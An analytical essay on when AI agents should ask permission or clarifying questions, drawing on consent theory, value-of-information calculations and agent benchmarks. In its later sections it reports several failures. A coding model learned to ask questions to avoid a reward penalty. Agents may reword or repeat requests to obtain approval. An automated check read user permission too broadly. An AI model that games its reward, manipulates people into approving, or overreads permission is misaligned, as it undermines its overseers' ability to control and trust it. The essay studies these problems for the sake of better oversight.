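A footnote in Enoch's article describes an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. You can therefore wrong your colleague by acting on a prediction that they would say yes, even if the prediction is correct.

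A predicted yes may also conflict with the person's commitments. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who, if awake, would give in to the fear of death and ask for the transfusion. He isn't sure how a doctor should treat this patient. An assistant faces a milder version of the problem when it predicts that an owner will say yes at midnight to something the owner would refuse in the morning.

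This is consistent with the claim that an answer you are certain to receive has no value as information. Suppose that deleting a folder without permission wrongs its owner, which is a loss of 3, and that interrupting the owner to ask is a loss of 2. An assistant that is certain of a yes should still ask, because asking lets it delete the folder *with* permission. An owner who finds the interruptions annoying can say once, "Delete anything I haven't opened in five years." That is actual consent to a rule, so the assistant only needs to check that the rule covers a given folder.

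### Records and the asker's own mistakes

A request with a predictable answer can also make clear who is responsible. If an organization needs to know who authorized a payment, an agent's accurate prediction that the manager would have approved it isn't enough. As with the exam question, someone has to give the known answer officially.

Such a record is useful only if the person could have refused and knew enough to do so. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now have to do almost all the oversight themselves, without the means to check an agent's work properly. If so, a reader may learn from a log full of approvals who will take the blame, but not whether anyone made a decision.

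Another reason to ask a question whose answer seems predictable is that the asker may be wrong about how predictable it is. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can make harmful or irreversible mistakes, and that no one can test every sequence of actions in advance. They conclude that people need to assess an agent's actions while it is running.

Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that an owner wants a folder gone, and that a wrong deletion would be a loss of 100 and an interruption a loss of 2. By the assistant's estimate, a truthful answer would prevent an expected loss of only 0.1, which doesn't justify interrupting the owner. But its designers have found that when it is this confident, it is wrong 5% of the time. By their estimate, the answer would prevent an expected loss of 5, so they should make the assistant ask. The request is a real question for the designers, although the assistant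 doesn't expect it to be worth the interruption. If the assistant learned its error rate and took it into account, it would have its own reason to ask.

This protection works only if the person doesn't repeat the machine's mistake. Mitchell and colleagues describe several reasons why people might. With *automation bias*, people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. With *anchoring*, people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. Repeated prompts can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the owner notices only one in five of the assistant's mistakes, the request prevents an expected loss of 1 instead of 5, and is no longer worth the interruption. Asking the owner to choose before seeing the assistant's recommendation might reduce anchoring, but it would take more of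 the owner's time.

### Testing a request

You can tell whether a machine's requests are genuine without knowing its intentions, by looking at what it does after a refusal, how it arranges its questions, and what its training rewards.

**Would a no change what happens?** Designers can refuse some requests in a safe test environment and see whether the agent stops, reaches the same result another way, or asks again. In the original example, 8 of the 28 owners who wanted to keep their folders carelessly said yes. If each of the 28 has an 8-in-28 chance of a careless yes every time, an assistant that asks up to three times will get a yes from about 64% of them. A request can also pass this test and still be manipulative, as in the example of the judge, who was free to acquit.

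The more the asker controls the wording, the evidence and the choice of respondent, the weaker a yes is as evidence of approval. To check the effect of the wording, someone else can reverse the question. If 90% of owners say yes to "Shall I delete this folder?" and 45% of a similar group say yes to "Shall I keep this folder?", then at least 35% would say yes to whichever question they were asked. Designers can also pick the respondent at random from the people with authority to decide, and have a different program choose the tests that an agent's work must pass.

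If a system's score counts approvals, it has a reason to seek them regardless of what it learns from them. Developers can create this incentive without intending to. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may use people's interactions with agents to train later models, which could reinforce poor oversight. If someone approved a request without reading it, that approval could then teach the next model that the action was a good one.

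Designers could instead score an assistant by how its decisions turn out, so that it gains as much from a no that saves a wanted folder as from a yes that removes an unwanted one. Someone other than the assistant would need to check the outcomes. The absence of complaints isn't enough, because an owner may not notice for years that a folder is missing.

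## Do present AI agents ask when the answer matters?

Present AI agents do not reliably ask when the answer matters. When researchers leave essential details out of a task, agents built on language models fail to ask many of the questions that would determine whether they succeed, and some also ask questions that make little difference. Agents can do better if their designers make them estimate what each question is worth, although these estimates are only as accurate as the model's probabilities.

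### Estimating the value of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model work through the value-of-information formula whenever it could either ask the user a question or act.

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, or each illness a patient might have.
2. The model writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
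3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply if each possibility were true. Together with the probabilities from step 1, this gives the chance of each reply.
4. The model estimates its probabilities again as if it had heard each reply.
5. The program uses these numbers to calculate the value of each question, then subtracts a fixed price for interrupting the user.

If any question scores above zero, the agent asks the best one and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

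Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, choosing a flight, and shopping online from a vague request. They compared it with agents that never asked, agents that asked a fixed number of questions, agents that decided for themselves when they were ready, and agents that kept asking until their stated confidence reached a threshold.

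Two of the games show how the stakes affect when an agent stops asking. A correct animal was worth 1, a correct diagnosis was worth 10, and each question deducted 0.05. By the eighth question about the animal, the estimated value of asking had fallen to 0.05, so the value-based agent stopped and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis. The value-based agent asked four more, because even a moderate chance of correcting a mistake was worth the interruption, and it changed its diagnosis.

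Dong and colleagues count 18 of 20 conditions in which their method matched or beat the best baseline, even though they tuned the baselines for each condition. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned the same average reward by asking about 1.5 questions as by always asking four. But the method did worse when interruptions were heavily penalized, as these scores for Gemini on the two guessing games show.

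| Price per question | Best tuned baseline | Value-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The best baseline in the bottom row asked no questions. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't do worse than that baseline on average, because it would ask only when it expected a net gain. So Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

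This could happen in step 4, for example. An agent that conditionalizes calculates its new probabilities from its old ones, but here the model makes a fresh estimate, so its estimates may not average out to the probabilities it started with.

Suppose the folder assistant is certain of a yes but would still raise its credence from 0.72 to 0.90 on hearing it. The formula would value its question at 5, the apparent gain from deleting the folder, when the right value is 0. An agent can therefore ask for a yes it fully expects even if its designers gave it the correct formula and never rewarded approval. The designers could catch this error by averaging the simulated credences and comparing the result with its present credence.

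The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful together but worthless separately.

### Missed questions and needless ones

An agent without such a calculation has to judge when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential details missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied the relevant detail if asked about one of these problems and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

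| Model | Tasks solved with all details | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| **Programming** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
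| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. An agent had to fill every gap to pass, so the drop in success makes agents look worse at asking questions than they were. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will fill all four in only 14% of attempts. It will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's score of 39% on databases.

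The last column roughly measures how good the questions were. It counts hits rather than bits of information. A miss could mean that the agent asked about something it could have looked up, worded the question too broadly, or asked about a detail that the researchers hadn't listed. The column also doesn't show how often the conversation already implied the answer.

The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work without asking the question that would have resolved its uncertainty.

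In other tests, agents asked too many questions as well as too few. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from the instructions for existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let agents question a simulated user. On tasks that involved using various software tools, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised each model's success rate by 32 percentage points, but Sonnet gained about 2.4 times as much per question. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

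But asking often isn't always wasteful. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in only 11% and gained nothing, although it had started higher, at 79%.

Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Sonnet about the user's time.

| What Sonnet was told | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
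| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Sonnet asked 62 more questions and scored 6.6 points higher when it was told nothing about the user's availability than when it was told the user was busy. When it was told the user was waiting, it asked a further 80 questions but gained only another 2.3 points. So Sonnet seems to have some sense of which questions matter most, though it also dropped some useful ones when it thought the user was busy.

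The results for the GPT models seem to conflict, since the models asked too much in one benchmark and too little in the other. The benchmarks tested different versions of the models, but they also had different kinds of gaps. Pu and colleagues removed details from the instructions, where an agent might notice immediately that they were missing. In the other benchmark, many gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

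Ordinary use also provides some evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping work is to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stops to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval (11%). This is what you would expect if Claude asks more when it is less sure, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

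### When the answer arrives

An agent that discovers gaps in its information as it works can't ask everything at the start, but an answer may lose its value while the agent carries on without it. For example, an agent that spends 30 steps building a report for calendar quarters may have to start again if it then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this loss using 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks. They inserted the missing detail as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the task normally took. The agents couldn't ask questions. For comparison, some agents had the full instructions from the start and others never got the detail. The study tested three or four models per task, with three attempts in each condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

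These are some of the success rates, again counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing | Known from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Using software tools** | | | | | |
| The goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Which data or files to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| **Repairing code** | | | | | |
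| The goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Which data or files to use | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

For tool use, agents that learned the goal early did nearly as well as those that knew it from the start, but those that learned it halfway through lost most of the benefit. Information about data and files lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of it themselves.

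Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The code repair results contradict this, since even an answer 90% of the way through was much better than none. In the table, late information did noticeable harm only when it concerned data for tool use, a row that covers just 28 combinations of task and model. An agent should ask early if it can, but a late question may still be worth asking.

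The researchers also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions would have been late in the tool-use tasks, but it isn't clear that asking earlier would have helped in the office tasks. Timing had made little difference there because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

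### What a 97% approval rate means

A permission prompt is a different kind of question, because the agent has already chosen an action and its software makes it wait for approval. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is for these prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Prompts can be useful even when users approve almost all of them. Suppose one command in a thousand would do 10,000 units of damage, and each prompt takes up time worth 1 unit. A user who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, and the refusals would still prevent an average of 10 units of damage per prompt.

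Permission prompts are less useful if people stop reading them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the numbers above, a prompt would save 1.7 early in the session, more than the time it takes, but only 0.5 later. Each extra prompt may therefore reduce the value of the ones that follow.

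Approval from such a user is also weak evidence that a command is safe. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and the user approves all of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, approval lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to about 0.87%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results in support of replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers had refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

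The approval rate alone can't show how attentive people are, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if the agent rarely proposed anything bad. Some users may also be supervising the work as a whole instead of checking each command. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

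### Predicting what people will permit

If most replies are predictable, software could predict them instead of asking people. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this with decisions about personal data. About 200 participants imagined training an assistant and said whether it could share items such as a passport number or a list of favorite films with particular tools. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time.

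The researchers then built a predictor from a language model, giving it some of a person's earlier answers along with choices predicted from similar people's answers. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, who granted permission in 69% of those decisions. The predictor was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident.

Without any of the person's earlier answers, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than predicting yes every time. Their answers about one to four tasks raised it to 77.7%.

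Whether 85% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The predictor predicted a yes in 15.2% of the cases where people had refused, or about 350 decisions. When it predicted a yes, it was right 92.8% of the time. If sharing wanted data is worth 10 and sharing unwanted data is worth −40, as with the folders, acting on a predicted yes is worth 0.928 × 10 − 0.072 × 40 = 6.4 on average. If a wrong disclosure is worth −400, the average is −19.5. An assistant could reasonably rely on the predictor when sharing film preferences but ask before sharing passport information.

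The test also left out every case in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which was more than half of all cases. If the assistant acted on a prediction of their reply, even a perfect one, it would not be doing what these people asked, because it would still not have their permission.

People's answers can also be a poor guide to what they should share. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would reproduce the mistake.

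Software can make a similar error with permission that a person has actually given. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated check had let through during real work. In most cases the check had detected the danger but had treated something the user said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't cover every similar action later in the session.

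### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked about more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa, so it probably learned skills that aren't specific to one kind of task.

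This reward is given for useful questions, whatever the answer turns out to be, but it doesn't depend on how much the answer matters. Without the bonus, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. With four gaps, the bonus lowers that threshold to about 15%. That makes sense in a benchmark where any unfilled gap makes the agent fail. In ordinary work, an agent trained this way might ask about many details that its user doesn't care about.

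A reward can also encourage questions by accident. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

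If an edit has a 40% chance of earning 1 and a 60% chance of losing 1, it earns −0.2 on average. A question earns 0, so the model does better to ask, even if it can predict exactly what the user will say. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits if they hadn't noticed the problem and changed the reward.

Composer asked questions to avoid a penalty, not to win approval. But Cursor also measures reactions that resemble approval or disapproval, such as whether users keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply. A model trained on such signals could learn to word its questions so that people agree and don't complain afterwards. The Composer episode doesn't show that this happened, but it shows that a model can learn to ask questions for reasons unrelated to the answers.
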